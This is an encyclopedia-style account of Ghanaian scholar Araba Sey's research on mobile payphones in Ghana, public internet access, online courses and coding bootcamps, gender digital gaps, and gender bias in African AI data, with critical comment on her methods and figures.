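# Araba Sey: career and research on digital technology, gender and AI in Africa

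## Training in Ghana and California, and the study of mobile phones in Ghana (to 2011)

Araba Sey is a Ghanaian communication scholar who studies who benefits and who is left out when governments, companies and aid agencies promote digital technology as a way out of poverty. She has worked at the University of Washington in Seattle, the United Nations University's institute in Macau and Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. The University of Edinburgh's profile *Araba Sey* lists gender equality, misinformation and artificial intelligence for development among her interests.

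Her field is ICT for development (ICT4D), the study and often the promotion of information and communication technologies as a way to improve lives in poorer countries. Much of its optimism rests on leapfrogging, the idea that a new technology lets poorer countries skip stages of development that richer ones went through. The mobile phone is the standard example. Mobile subscriptions took about 15 years to overtake fixed lines in the UK and 5 years in Tanzania, as Seyram Avle notes in a chapter on Ghana's new media industry, and in many parts of Africa landlines never became common. The usual caution against this optimism is that groups differ in their access to digital technology, their skills in using it and what they gain from it, which is known as digital inequality. A country can have many phone subscriptions even though many phone owners can't afford to make calls, which is roughly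 what Sey found in Ghana.

### Training

Sey took a master's degree at the University of Ghana and moved to the United States in 2002, according to *The business has spoil*, a profile Ferreira wrote when Sey was a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa. She then took a doctorate in communication at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School, where one of her supervisors was Manuel Castells, the sociologist known for his theory of the "network society". Her dissertation, *Mobile communication and development*, is dated 2008 in the reference list of a chapter she wrote later. Her professional background also includes journalism, advertising and business management, according to Research ICT Africa's profile *Araba Sey*.

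While a PhD candidate, she co-wrote *Mobile Communication and Society* with Castells, Mireia Fernández-Ardèvol and Jack Linchuan Qiu. USC Annenberg announced the book in *New Castells book assesses impact of wireless technology on society* (2006). It covers adoption, work, family life, youth culture and politics across several continents, and has a chapter on development. Campbell's (2007) review called it arguably the most comprehensive cross-cultural account of the subject, but pointed out that in many places it had only exploratory studies to draw on. Evidence that mobile phones raised productivity in developing countries was still missing. There were good examples of people working more flexibly and saving the cost of a journey, but little else.

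### The fieldwork

Sey began her own research by asking how Ghanaians were adapting mobile phones to local conditions. On a visit in 2005 she found mobile payphones everywhere. These were mobile phones on which small traders sold calls by the minute, usually at the roadside. They seemed to help poor people by letting those without a phone make calls and those without a job sell them. She returned six months later to study the payphones. About a quarter of the way through her interviews, she told Ferreira, operators began repeatedly telling her that "the business has spoil."

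Sey's study of a success had become a study of its decline. With help from a professor at the University of Ghana, she turned to the sustainable livelihoods approach, a way of studying poverty that looks at the resources people use to make a living and the shocks they face. It suited what she was seeing because it draws attention to what happens to traders when their industry changes.

The fullest account of the fieldwork is *I need my own mobile phone* (Sey, 2007), her December 2007 report on a doctoral grant from IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research. It describes three main sites in southern Ghana. Apemanim, a farming village, then had 329 people and two payphone operators. Prampram, a fishing community outside Accra, had about 10,000 people and 40 operators. Osu, a commercial part of Accra, had 44,000 people and more than 50 operators. Between June 2006 and January 2007, Sey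 interviewed a senior manager at each of the four mobile networks, five phone sellers, 15 payphone operators and 25 phone users, many of them several times. She also went through company records. In July and August 2007 she followed up with surveys of 96 operators and 197 phone users (118 with a mobile subscription, 79 without), which extended as far as the Upper West region.

None of these samples was random. Sey found her interviewees through personal contacts and then through their referrals. Almost 60% of the subscribers in the survey had a university education. She acknowledges these limits and applies her statistical tests only to the people she surveyed.

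### How the payphones rose and fell

Mobile payphones in Ghana arose from a technical fault. Callers on the fixed lines of Ghana Telecom, the national operator, could not reach customers of Spacefon, the largest mobile network. This was a serious problem for communication centres, the private shops where people went to make calls, because they all used Ghana Telecom lines. Popular accounts of mobile payphones in other countries, by contrast, present them as a scheme for giving poor people an income.

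Scancom, the company behind Spacefon, held a series of meetings with the shop owners and offered to sell them desktop phones fitted with Spacefon SIM cards. A call from one of these to a Spacefon customer stayed within Spacefon's own network and didn't go through Ghana Telecom. Scancom meant to restrict the phones to well-established centres, but other people obtained some of them and began selling calls from kiosks, hair salons and the side of the road. Customers called the service "Space-to-Space". Scancom had not planned this but didn't object, since the traders brought it more calls. Most of the traders started in the second half of 2004. Sey writes that there were "supposedly" more than 25,000 by the end of 2005, but she gives no source for the number.

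This succeeded in spreading access. About 57% of the people in her survey lived within ten minutes of a payphone. The traders also did good business for a while, largely because of how the networks sold airtime. Spacefon's cheapest prepaid scratch card had cost 75,000 cedis, about $8, when the minimum wage was roughly $2 a day. People who owned a phone but ran out of airtime before payday would go to a payphone.

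In 2005, the networks introduced electronic transfers. A vendor could send airtime from one phone to another without a card, in amounts as small as 7,000 cedis, or about 75 US cents. A payphone call of two to three minutes cost 5,000 to 10,000 cedis, so a customer could put airtime on a personal phone for about the price of one short payphone call.

Airtime transfers also gave customers more for their money. Payphone calls cost about 2,500 to 3,300 cedis a minute, and operators charged by the full minute. Customers often argued about this, and one argument ended in a fist fight. The smallest transfer bought three to five minutes, depending on the network, at 1,400 to 2,300 cedis a minute, and the networks billed by the second. A call of two minutes and ten seconds counted as three minutes at a payphone and cost at least 7,500 cedis. On the caller's own phone it cost between 3,000 and 5,000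 cedis, and the caller kept the remaining airtime.

Payphones still had a few uses. An accounting technician named Eric told Sey that when he had only 2,500 cedis, he could not buy a transfer but could make one urgent call. Others used payphones when their battery ran down, or to reach a debtor who had stopped answering calls from their number. These uses brought operators little income. *Managing the cost of mobile communication in Ghana*, a later chapter by Sey on the same research, gives sales from one urban operator's books of $212 in a week of October 2004, $53 in the same week of 2005 and $33 in a week of July 2006.

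Sey calls the transfers the "deathblow", and her interviews support her, since subscribers repeatedly said that they used a payphone only after failing to find someone selling transfers. But the $212 dates from before many of the 25,000 competitors had opened. Some of the drop between 2004 and 2005 probably came from crowding, and sales records from a handful of traders can't separate the two causes. Sey also dates the profitable years differently in two publications, from 2003 to 2005 in the 2007 report and from 2002 to 2004 in the later chapter. If the boom was over by the end of 2004, something the networks introduced in 2005 can't have ended it. It is safest to conclude that the transfers finished off a trade that was already under pressure.

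Sey's two accounts also differ a little on why the networks did it. In the 2007 report, they were responding to the demand for small amounts of airtime that payphones had revealed. In the later chapter, a network manager says that printing, importing and shipping cards had become expensive, and Sey treats that as the larger motive. If so, the operators lost most of their customers mainly because the networks were cutting the cost of cards.

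### A tool for making a living, or a living

Sey concludes that phones serve poor people better as a "livelihood resource", used in their existing work and family life, than as a source of livelihood. A small trader in a fast-moving industry has little money to invest and no say over prices or new products. Payphone operators were also vulnerable because their customers could buy phones of their own. Falling phone and airtime prices helped users but hurt operators. Sey advises poor people to treat selling phone services as one income among several.

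The other half of Sey's conclusion, that phones help people in the lives they already lead, rests on how her respondents used them. Asked for their main reason for making calls, 43% named family matters, 21% business and 15% chatting with friends. Among rural respondents, 44% said they mostly called family about money, compared with 18% of urban respondents. Fishermen in Prampram phoned each other from the water about good and bad fishing areas, and called customers and suppliers. Of the few phone owners in Apemanim, only the two payphone operators used their phones for work. Sey's explanation is that a fisherman with a boat can change direction when he hears of a better market, while a subsistence farmer with no transport and a bad road will go to the nearest one whatever he hears by phone.

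Paul, a carpenter Sey interviewed, bought a phone in 2000 to keep in touch with customers but sold it a few months later because he couldn't afford to use it. Five years later, his pastor gave him another. By then his business was picking up and he could buy airtime in small amounts, and the phone helped him get work. In his case, the business had to reach a certain level before a phone was useful. This is only one case, but it is a good reason to be careful about crediting the phone when phone owners earn more than other people.

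Slater and Kwami (2005) had reached a similar view in *Embeddedness and escape*, based on a year of ethnography in Ghana, mostly in Mamobi, a poor and largely Muslim area of Accra. They found that people used mobile phones to manage the family, friendship and business ties they already had, but they emphasised the burden of those ties more than Sey does. A quick call, or just a missed call, let a person in the city meet an obligation to relatives without travelling or spending much. By contrast, young people in the same area used internet cafés mainly to chat with strangers abroad, hoping the contact would lead to something.

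### Testing the conclusion

Sey's survey data supported only one of her four hypotheses. She expected people without a subscription to use payphones more often than subscribers and spend more on them, and rural people to use them more often than urban people but spend less. Non-subscribers did use Space-to-Space phones somewhat more (49% at least weekly, against 38%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups spent an average of about 19,000 cedis a week. Rural users spent less than urban users, about 15,000 cedis against 21,000, but the comparison included only 33 rural people and the difference was not significant.

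The one hypothesis she counts as supported is that rural people used payphones more often. These are the figures for making calls:

| Use of a Space-to-Space payphone | Urban (150 people) | Rural (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a day | 22% | 8.5% |
| At least once a week | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| At least once a month | 17.3% | 10.6% |
| At least once a year | 8% | 6.4% |
| Never | 33.3% | 36.2% |

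Sey adds the first two rows together, which gives almost 47% for rural respondents and 41% for urban ones. But this treats daily and weekly callers the same. If each daily user is counted as seven calls a week and each weekly user as one, and the rest are left out, urban respondents average about 1.7 calls a week and rural ones about 1.0. Her significance test (a chi-square test, p = 0.04) doesn't support the hypothesis either, because it shows only that the two columns differ somewhere, not which group uses payphones more. The data fit the opposite claim, that urban respondents use payphones more, at least as well.

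Her main conclusion, that payphones were a poor long-term living, rests on prices, sales records and interviews, so it would stand without the tests. Her further suggestion that rural and urban people, and subscribers and non-subscribers, behaved much alike is less convincing, because finding no significant difference in small, non-random samples is weak evidence that the groups are similar.

Mobile money, which lets people store and send money by phone, is a harder test, because this direct financial use of the phone hardly existed when Sey did her interviews. Avle, Quartey and Hutchful (2018), in *Research on Mobile Phone Data in the Global South*, cite several studies that associate the use of M-Pesa, the Kenyan service, with higher spending and savings, including among people who previously had no bank account. The causation could run either way, as Paul's story suggests. But if M-Pesa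 caused even part of the difference, phones have brought poor people economic gains well beyond those Sey recorded. The gains would still go to people who use the service, the side of her distinction she was hopeful about, and sending money to relatives depends on the same family ties that her rural respondents already kept up by phone.

It is unclear whether small traders did better from mobile money than they had from payphones. Mobile money also uses roadside agents, and it developed fairly directly from the payphone years. According to Avle and colleagues, people in places like Ghana first sent each other value as phone credit through agents, and mobile money grew out of that practice. An agent who turns cash into electronic money should be safer than a payphone operator in one respect, because customers who bought phones stopped needing payphones but still need someone to take their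 cash. Like payphone operators, though, agents depend on a service that a much larger company designs and can change. The M-Pesa findings cover customers' spending and savings, not agents' earnings. Finding out whether Sey's warning about small traders applies to agents would take income records over several years, like the ones she got from a few payphone operators.

### What the later articles add

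After moving to the University of Washington, Sey published several works based on this research. In *Exploring mobile phone-sharing practices in Ghana* (Sey, 2009), she challenged the idea, common in ICT4D at the time, that sharing phones was a good way to bring service to the poor. Sharing helped her respondents in times of need, but most wanted their own phones and wanted to share less. One man in the earlier interviews had said that using a public payphone made him feel "cheap".

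Sey published two articles in 2011. *We use it different, different* takes its title from Wofa, a Prampram fisherman whom she had asked how he and his colleagues used their phones. *New Media Practices in Ghana* reviews existing literature on phones, the internet, new media production and gaming, and is one of five country studies that Horst and Wallis (2011) introduced. In it, Sey argues that mobile phones keep Ghanaians linked to resources close to home, while the internet points them towards richer countries and the hope of quick money, sometimes by criminal means. This is close to what Slater and Kwami had found in Mamobi, but the article is a review, so it doesn't independently test their finding.

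The chapter on managing the cost of calls has the sharpest argument of the group. Sey argues that celebrating the ingenuity of poor phone users in Africa, as other researchers had done, draws attention away from the price of a call. She does not dispute that their workarounds were clever, but says people relied on them because they could not afford to use the phone normally. Of the subscribers she surveyed, 62% had two or more SIM cards, so that they could call each network at its own cheaper rate. People "flashed" each other, ringing once and hanging up, to say hello or to get the other person to pay for the call. Many, particularly the young, kept their long conversations for the free calling hours, between 11 pm and 5 am. In 2007, a call cost 10 to 22 US cents a minute, and about 40% of Ghanaians lived below the poverty line. More than a third of the subscribers she surveyed named the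 cost of airtime as the main drawback of owning a phone, and over half of those without a subscription said it was the main reason they didn't have one.

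## Research on public internet access and online courses at the University of Washington

While writing up her Ghana research, Sey took up the related question of what people gain from using computers and internet connections they don't own. She studied this at the Technology and Social Change Group (TASCHA), part of the University of Washington's Information School. An undated profile, *Araba Benyiwa Sey (Dr.)*, lists her there as a research associate studying public access. By 2013 she was a research assistant professor. According to Ferreira, she became a visiting professor at Rhodes University in January 2014 at the invitation of Lorenzo Dalvit, who held a chair in media and mobile communications there. She was still a research assistant professor at Washington when she and her colleague Maria Garrido wrote *Coding bootcamps* (2016) for ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency,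 before Sey moved to Macau.

### The Global Impact Study

Her main work at TASCHA was the Global Impact Study, a five-year project (2007–2012) on public access venues: libraries, internet cafés and telecentres. Telecentres are shared computer centres that governments or aid agencies usually support. IDRC and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation paid for the project as part of a research programme worth 7.9 million Canadian dollars. IDRC had also funded Sey's doctoral fieldwork. Sey was the project's research lead and first author of its final report, which she wrote with five others. Chris Coward, TASCHA's director, was principal investigator.

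In *Connecting people for development*, Sey, Coward and colleagues (2013) asked what social and economic effects public access has, how large they are and how the benefits compare with the costs. The project covered Bangladesh, Botswana, Brazil, Chile, Ghana, Lithuania, the Philippines and South Africa, though the data from Botswana were not available in time for the report. Researchers made inventories of venues in six of the countries and did case studies in all eight. In five (Bangladesh, Brazil, Chile, Ghana and the Philippines), they also ran national surveys of venue operators, users and non-users. The user survey covered 1,000 people in each country, according to *Public access to ICTs in Ghana*, an account of the early results by the consultancy Integra.

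Most users of public internet venues were young, male, urban and of middling income and education. IDRC's *Global Impact Study* catalogue page gives figures from a 2012 working paper by Sciadas, Lyons and colleagues, to which Sey contributed: 65% of users were male, 40% were under 20, 44% were students and 82% had at least a secondary education. In Ghana, about a quarter of users had an internet connection at home, compared with no more than 6% of the population. In Chile, a third of users were connected at home, compared with at least 38% of the population.

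Forty-eight percent of users said they came mainly because they lacked access to the internet (33%) or a computer (15%). This differs from the share who had no other access, because someone without a computer could give a different main reason. Users with a connection at home said they came for better equipment, faster connections and help from staff, or because they had to compete with relatives for the family computer.

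People mostly used public internet access for communication and entertainment. Over half of users reported a positive effect on contact with family and friends, meeting new people, education, saving time and access to services that help people find work. Between 25% and 40% reported a positive effect on their income, financial savings, dealings with government, local language and culture, or remittances. Few reported harm. The most common complaints, from 10–20% of users, were about the time and money they spent.

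For 40% of users, a venue was also the most important place for learning to use a computer, and for 50% it was the most important place for learning to use the internet. Sey and colleagues call this "a majority of users", but neither figure is more than half.

Sey and colleagues measured the size of an effect by the share of users who reported it, because they judged this more feasible than measuring how much users' lives had changed. The percentages are therefore a guide to how widespread the benefits were, but they show very little about how large the benefits were. For example, a user who found a permanent job through a venue and one who earned a little extra once would both count as reporting a positive effect on income.

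### What would have happened without the venues

A more serious difficulty is that users' reports of benefit, however many there are, can't show whether public internet access made the difference. A student who revises at an internet café and passes an exam may be right to say the café helped, but might also have passed with a borrowed textbook. Over 90% of users said they had succeeded in what they came to do, but Sey and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out the influence of users' own motivation and ability, or tell whether users were right to think they had succeeded.

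The researchers tried several ways to address the problem. The most direct was to ask users what they would do if the venues were no longer available. Over half said they would use computers less, with the largest expected drops in Bangladesh and Ghana. These answers are useful evidence about access, especially in those two countries, but weaker evidence about education or income, because people can use computers less without harming either.

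Another approach was to measure what people spent on travel to the venues. If someone regularly pays a bus fare to reach a library, the visits are presumably worth at least the fare to them. Average travel spending ranged from $83 a year in Brazil to $152 in Ghana, after adjustment for local prices. This is better evidence than opinions about benefits because it is based on money people reported spending. The higher figure for Ghana doesn't show that Ghanaians valued the venues more than Brazilians did, since they may have lived further away.

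The researchers also asked people who didn't use venues how much they would pay to keep them open for others. The answers ranged from $2 in Bangladesh to $101 in the Philippines, a much wider gap than the one between the two countries' incomes. The amounts are hard to take literally because nobody had to pay them, but comparisons within one country are more believable. In Chile, where many libraries offered good internet services, people said they would pay about $49 to keep libraries open, $16 for telecentres and $7 for internet cafés.

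Sey and colleagues conclude that public access "contributes" to what people achieve, though one can't necessarily say that it causes particular effects. This modest claim fits what most users described, which was a venue helping alongside school, family and their own effort. But saying that the café contributed to the exam result still implies that the student would have done worse, or been less likely to pass, without it. Showing that would require comparing similar people with and without a venue nearby, ideally from before it opened. The non-users in the surveys can't serve as the comparison group, because they differed from users in many other ways and 68% of them reported benefiting from venues themselves, through relatives or friends who went.

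The case for the venues is strongest on access and skills, where it is easier to tell what would have happened without them. Most people in rural Bangladesh would have had no public access without telecentres. Nearly half of the Bangladeshi users asked staff for help on all or most visits. Someone who has never used a computer and has nobody at home to teach them probably learns more with a venue than without one.

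### Games, phones and the case against telecentres

By the time the report came out, many development agencies had lost interest in public access. Mobile phones were spreading, and ICTworks, a website on technology in development, named them as one reason people doubted the venues' usefulness. Critics also complained that the venues served the wrong people, and that those people spent their time on games and chat.

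Sey and colleagues reply to the first complaint that a country gains in the long run when more people of any background get online, and that young people matter particularly for its future. They add that poorer users had much the same experiences inside the venues as richer ones, and in several cases were more likely to report gains in access and skills. That may all be true, but it only partly answers the criticism, because a donor who pays for a telecentre to reach poor people wants to know how many of them come. A better answer is that the type of venue matters. Libraries and telecentres did more to welcome women than internet cafés did, and were six times as likely to offer training.

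Their reply about games and chat is more convincing. They distinguish routine uses, such as email, which people do on nearly every visit, from episodic ones, such as looking for a job or reading about an illness, which they do a few times a year or less. Counting activities will therefore always make a venue look frivolous. A library that helps someone find work once in three years may have been worth having, even if that person played games on all their other visits. People may also use email or social networks to hear about jobs.

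Sey and her co-authors are less careful about whether games teach anything. In discussing their findings, they write that playing games "may build" computer skills useful at work, but in their advice to governments they write that their research "shows" this. The weaker claim is safer because users were judging their own skills.

Sey and colleagues concluded that public access venues were still necessary despite mobile phones, since the great majority of venue users already had a phone and still came. They advised governments and donors to keep supporting public access, particularly in rural areas, and to provide it in existing libraries, which were largely unused for this purpose in every surveyed country except Chile. They thought venues should work with phones, for instance by letting people print from them or connect them to Wi-Fi.

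A survey of people inside venues is bound to find phone owners who still go to venues, so former users are more informative. About 75% of them had stopped going after they got a private computer and internet connection, not counting phones, which leaves at most a quarter who could have left because of a phone. The researchers were therefore probably right that phones had not yet replaced the venues. But their fieldwork was over by 2012, before cheap smartphones were common in most of these countries, so it can't support the same conclusion now.

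Many of the former users had relied on public access until they could get their own, much as the payphone customers Sey had seen in Ghana left once they could afford airtime on their own phones. Sey and colleagues put more weight on people who kept coming despite having a connection at home, and argue that public access can be a permanent complement to private access as well as a temporary substitute for it. Evidence from Lithuania suggests that this applies more to libraries than to internet cafés, since home connections were driving the cafés out of business while the libraries continued to do well. The cafés sold little except access, whereas people had other reasons to visit a library. The advice to use libraries is therefore the soundest of the report's recommendations.

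### Online courses and coding bootcamps

TASCHA also studied whether people could use the internet to train for work. Its largest such project was a study of massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join and are often free. Sey was not an author or named contributor. Her colleagues Garrido and Lucas Koepke wrote the study with Scott Andersen of IREX, a development organisation. Dalvit, Sey's host at Rhodes, led the South African research. The study was part of a $1.55 million initiative that the US Agency for International Development and CourseTalk, a course review site, launched publicly in March 2015 (Valerio, 2015, *In 3 developing countries, an effort to deepen research on MOOCs*).

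According to TASCHA, the researchers worked in Colombia, South Africa and the Philippines, where they surveyed 1,400 people who had taken a MOOC and 2,250 who had not, all between 18 and 35 years old. They also interviewed employers and officials. In *An examination of MOOC usage for professional workforce development outcomes*, Garrido, Koepke and Andersen (2016) found that 49% of users had earned a certificate and another 30% had completed a course. They compare this with the single-digit completion rates others had reported elsewhere.

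The comparison is misleading because the high figure and the low ones could both be true of the same students. Campus Technology's *Half of MOOC Users in Developing Countries Get Certificates* (2016) explained that the 49% are people who had a certificate from at least one course. Completion rates usually count enrolments. If 100 people each sign up for ten courses and 79 of them finish exactly one, 79% of the people have completed a course, but only 7.9% of the enrolments have ended in completion.

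The most common reason for taking a MOOC was to gain specific job skills (61%), and women were more likely than men to finish. Half of the non-users cited lack of time and only 4% lack of a computer, although officials thought infrastructure and skills were the main obstacle. Garrido and colleagues also report that 80% of MOOC users had low or middle incomes, but because this figure combines the two groups, it doesn't show how many were poor. Employers generally thought well of MOOCs but said that seeing one on an applicant's CV made no difference to whom they hired.

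Sey's contribution to this subject was the ITU report on coding bootcamps, short intensive courses that train people to work as programmers. Garrido and Sey reviewed the websites of 40 providers in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the United States and Europe, interviewed 22 of them and read media coverage. They identified four kinds of bootcamp. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, the traditional kind is a "Ready-to-Work" course of 12 to 24 weeks, which appeals because it offers motivated people a quick way to learn skills that employers want and formal education often fails to provide.

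Sey later applied a warning from the report to training in AI. In *Case Studies on AI Skills Capacity-building and AI in Workforce Development*, Sey and Mudongo (2023) cite the report for the point that rapid training can raise expertise in the short term but might eventually produce a narrowly skilled workforce, fit mainly for entry-level jobs. They add, without citing a source, that formal education may produce graduates who are less ready for work but know more, think more critically and are better prepared for management.

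The warning is plausible, but it is a judgement about what might happen. Websites, press coverage and interviews with providers can't show where bootcamp graduates are ten years later, or how they compare with people who went to university. If anything, providers would probably make their courses sound better than they are. The World Bank's *Coding Bootcamps* (2017) lists "short termism" among the main criticisms of bootcamps, alongside doubts about graduates' programming skills and employability. It also notes that most of the early evidence came from providers. The World Bank then set up a project to compare the employment of bootcamp participants with that of people without the training.

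## Gender and digital technology: the United Nations University, EQUALS and a 2020 brief on AI

Most of the users in the Global Impact Study were men. Gender differences became Sey's main subject in her next post, as Principal Research Fellow at the United Nations University's institute in Macau. There she led the research group of EQUALS, a global partnership for gender equality in digital technology, according to United Nations University's *Gender Equality Featured by UNU Sustainable Development Explorer*. Her biography in EQUALS Research Group's *Evidence to Impact* (2025) dates her leadership from 2017 to 2019. She left for Research ICT Africa in February 2020.

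ITU, UN Women, the International Trade Centre, the mobile industry association GSMA and the United Nations University founded EQUALS in 2016 to close the digital gap between women and men by 2030. The partnership had three coalitions, for access, skills and leadership, and the research group was to provide evidence for all three. In December 2017, representatives of 22 academic institutions met in Macau to set the group's agenda. The announcement, EQUALS's *Global Experts Chart Course to use Knowledge to Bridge Digital Gender Divide*, says that poor information can hide problems and make progress look smaller than it is.

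### Taking Stock

The group's first report, *Taking Stock* (Sey and Hafkin, 2019), came out in March 2019, some months later than planned. It contains work by 53 researchers. Nancy Hafkin is a specialist in information technology, gender and development. Sey's team in Macau wrote most of the first part, a review of official statistics, academic research and reports from companies and agencies, mostly as they stood in June 2018. The review's quality depended on that of the data others had collected. The second part consists of 12 chapters by members of the group and invited authors. One chapter, on the global South, uses nationally representative surveys from 17 countries, according to LIRNEasia's *AfterAccess chapter in UNU-Equals report on gender digital equality* (2019).

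The review follows the three EQUALS themes. Access means using or owning a computer, a phone or an internet connection. Skills range from copying a file to writing software. Leadership includes holding any job in the technology industry, senior or not, and starting a company.

The review reports that about 250 million fewer women than men were online in 2017. GSMA estimated that women in low- and middle-income countries were 10% less likely than men to own a mobile phone and 26% less likely to use mobile internet. In the countries covered by a World Bank survey of personal finance, women were 33% less likely than men to use mobile money. Don Rodney Junio, who wrote the chapter on access, concludes that the gap widens as technology becomes more sophisticated and expensive. Sey had seen something similar in Ghana, where owning a phone did not mean being able to afford calls.

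The gaps in skills and jobs were wider. Across 49 countries, an average of 3.5% of women and 7.8% of men said they could write a computer program. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 1.4% of female workers and 5.5% of male workers had jobs developing, maintaining or operating digital systems.

Most of the figures on skills are self-reported, and Sey and Hafkin's contributors warn that men tend to overrate their digital skills while women underrate theirs. The OECD's adult skills survey tests people instead. In one task, people act as job seekers who must find an employment agency online, judge the information and register. More men than women reached the top level, but the differences were moderate, at 5.1 percentage points in Japan and 3.7 in the UK. Some of the gap in programming may therefore reflect differences in confidence, although the OECD test measures a different, more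 everyday skill.

In Iceland, 12% of women said they could program, more than three times the average for women in the 49 countries. The figure for men was 11.9 points higher, at about 24%. A single national figure of roughly 18% would look like a success for everyone and hide the fact that men were about twice as likely to report the skill. Gender-disaggregated data, meaning figures reported separately for women and men, are intended to show such differences.

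The way the review measures gaps can mislead too. It usually subtracts one percentage from the other, which makes the programming gap widest in rich countries such as Luxembourg and Iceland and very small in Zimbabwe and Egypt. A gap in percentage points can't be large where hardly anyone programs, so the figures don't show that poorer countries are more equal. If 1% of men and 0.5% of women in a country can program, the gap is only half a point, but men are twice as likely to have the skill, just as in Iceland.

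### Does the gap close as more people get online?

A main finding of *Taking Stock* is that the gender gap persists whatever a country's income or overall level of access. In Africa, the gap in internet use grew between 2013 and 2017. Germany and Austria were among the ten countries where women lagged furthest behind men in percentage points. The report's explanation is that culture and institutions shape who gets to use technology, so more connections alone won't make use equal.

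This finding now looks too strong for internet use. ITU defines parity as a ratio between 0.98 and 1.02 when the percentage of women online is divided by the percentage of men. According to ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025), this ratio rises closely with a country's level of development, and Europe and the Americas have reached parity. The finding holds up better for advanced skills. European Commission data in the 2019 review show no difference between women and men in basic digital skills, but 31% of men and 27% of women reported skills above that level.

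ITU revises its old estimates, which makes it harder to compare global figures for 2019 with current ones. Engineering News' *Internet uptake growing, but with a widening digital gender divide* reported ITU's original 2019 figures, which had 52% of women and 42% of men offline, a ratio of women's to men's internet use of 0.83. In ITU's *Digital gender parity is still a distant prospect* (2023), the ratio for 2019 had become 0.90, and two years later it was 0.92. The latest figures come from ITU (2026).

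| Year and estimate | Women online | Men online | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, as first published | 48% | 58% | 0.83 |
| 2019, as revised in 2025 | not given | not given | 0.92 |
| 2025 | 71% | 77% | 0.92 |
| 2026 | 74% | 79% | 0.94 |

Most of the large apparent improvement between the first and last rows comes from the revision. The revised figures show no global progress between 2019 and 2025, then a little in 2026. That small gain is uncertain because ITU also revised its 2025 estimate of the number of people online.

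Africa has improved more than the world as a whole, with its ratio rising from 0.70 to 0.78 between 2019 and 2025. It still has the widest gap of any region, with 31% of women and 40% of men online in 2025, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. The gap in mobile internet use has also narrowed. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that women in low- and middle-income countries are 12% behind men, less than half the gap reported in *Taking Stock*.

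### Barriers in technology careers

Sey and Hafkin group the obstacles to equality into six kinds: infrastructure, money, ability, interest, safety, and social and institutional settings. Career obstacles include harassment, discrimination, unequal pay, long hours combined with unpaid work at home, and difficulty raising money for a business. They admit that studies of the barriers sometimes contradict each other, even within one country, and that nobody has found a single strategy that works.

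A news item about the report by the United Nations University was headlined "Barriers, not the Pipeline, Prevent Gender Equality in Tech". The "pipeline" is a common explanation for the shortage of women in technology, which holds that companies can't hire women because too few girls study the right subjects. The news item added that women who do acquire the skills are still marginalised.

The figures above support this somewhat. Men were about 2.2 times as likely as women to say they could program, but 3.9 times as likely to hold a specialist job. If skill were the only obstacle, the two ratios would probably be closer. But they cover different sets of countries, and being able to write a simple program doesn't qualify someone for a specialist job.

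The same volume also has evidence for the pipeline explanation. At secondary school, girls tend to have less confidence and interest in science and mathematics than boys. Test results don't explain much of this. In an international comparison of 15-year-olds, girls scored only 8 points below boys in mathematics and 4 below in science, and 27 above them in reading. It seems likely that both explanations are partly right, and that what girls hear about jobs in technology affects what they choose to study.

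Sey and Hafkin couldn't settle such questions for most of the world because the data didn't exist. Only 78 economies reported computer use separately for women and men: 34 in Europe, 25 in Asia, 13 in the Americas and 6 in Africa. Few countries had figures for several years, and official statistics on online abuse were patchy. The editors also wanted data to take account of poverty, age, disability and education as well as gender. Averages for all women can hide these differences.

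### The 2020 brief on gender and AI

*Taking Stock* covered AI only in one chapter and some case material. Sey took up the subject after joining Research ICT Africa, in a policy brief with Shamira Ahmed, *An African perspective on gender and artificial intelligence needs African data* (2020). The brief starts from the fact that algorithms learn from data about the real world. Most traditional data sets have left out women and other marginalised groups, so an AI system trained on them can repeat old biases or create new ones.

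The problem is probably worst where data on women are scarcest. The Africa Portal summary of *An African Perspective on Gender and Artificial Intelligence Needs African Data* describes the continent's gaps as "data deserts" and warns that governments are being urged to adopt AI quickly without considering the side effects. Western researchers have written a good deal about gender and AI, but Sey and Ahmed found little work on the subject from Africa. Most of the African literature was commentary on what AI could do for national development.

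The 2020 brief on AI recommends that African governments make it possible to collect gender-disaggregated data on how AI and other systems are delivered, who uses them and with what results. It also recommends that they support research that anticipates how AI will affect women and men from different walks of life, and that they check whether data and findings from abroad apply locally.

An example from *Taking Stock* supports the last request. In most rich countries, more women than men use social media, but a Pew survey found that considerably more men than women used it in Ghana, Kenya and Senegal. A company or ministry that assumed the pattern in rich countries held in Ghana, and used social media to reach women there, would miss many of them.

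According to Africa Portal's summary, Africa has "little or no" gender-disaggregated data on digital access and skills. "Little" is fair, but "no" is slightly overstated, since Research ICT Africa itself had published a study of gender indicators in Africa as early as 2012.

A bigger difficulty is that "data" in this argument means both statistics about women, such as how many have a phone or how many a lending system turns down, and the records used to train an algorithm. Better statistics can show that a system treats women badly, but they don't fix it. If a lender trains a system on phone records, women who share a relative's phone will hardly appear in them, and a national survey won't add them. Adding more women to the records may not be enough either. If loan officers used to refuse women who would have repaid, a system trained on equal numbers of women and men can still learn to refuse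 them. Sey and Ahmed's request for data on outcomes is useful because it would show the refusals, whatever their cause.

More data about women can also harm them. Records of whom a woman calls and where she goes might help a lender judge her fairly, but an abusive partner could use them to find her. *Taking Stock* had listed surveillance, location tracking and privacy violations among the dangers women face online, and recommended building privacy protections into technology, but none of the brief's three requests mentions privacy.

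Omotubora, Sennaike and colleagues (2026) take up this problem in work on Africa, *Women experience privacy differently*, which draws on a project about gender, privacy and AI in education. They argue that privacy violations involving AI fall disproportionately on women, and that women's experience of privacy affects how they engage with the technology. They propose a toolkit, Gender Equality and Inclusion by Design, for considering gender and privacy at every stage of an AI system's life.

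If they are right, careless data collection could defeat Sey and Ahmed's purpose, because women who expect a service to expose them may avoid it, leaving even fewer women in the records. The risk is smaller for statistics than for training data. A regulator can publish the percentage of women whom a system refuses without identifying any of them, whereas a developer usually needs individual records. The case for the brief's first request is therefore strong, provided that the collectors protect the data. Whether to gather more personal records to train AI depends much more on who will hold the records and what they may legally do with them.

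### The 2025 report

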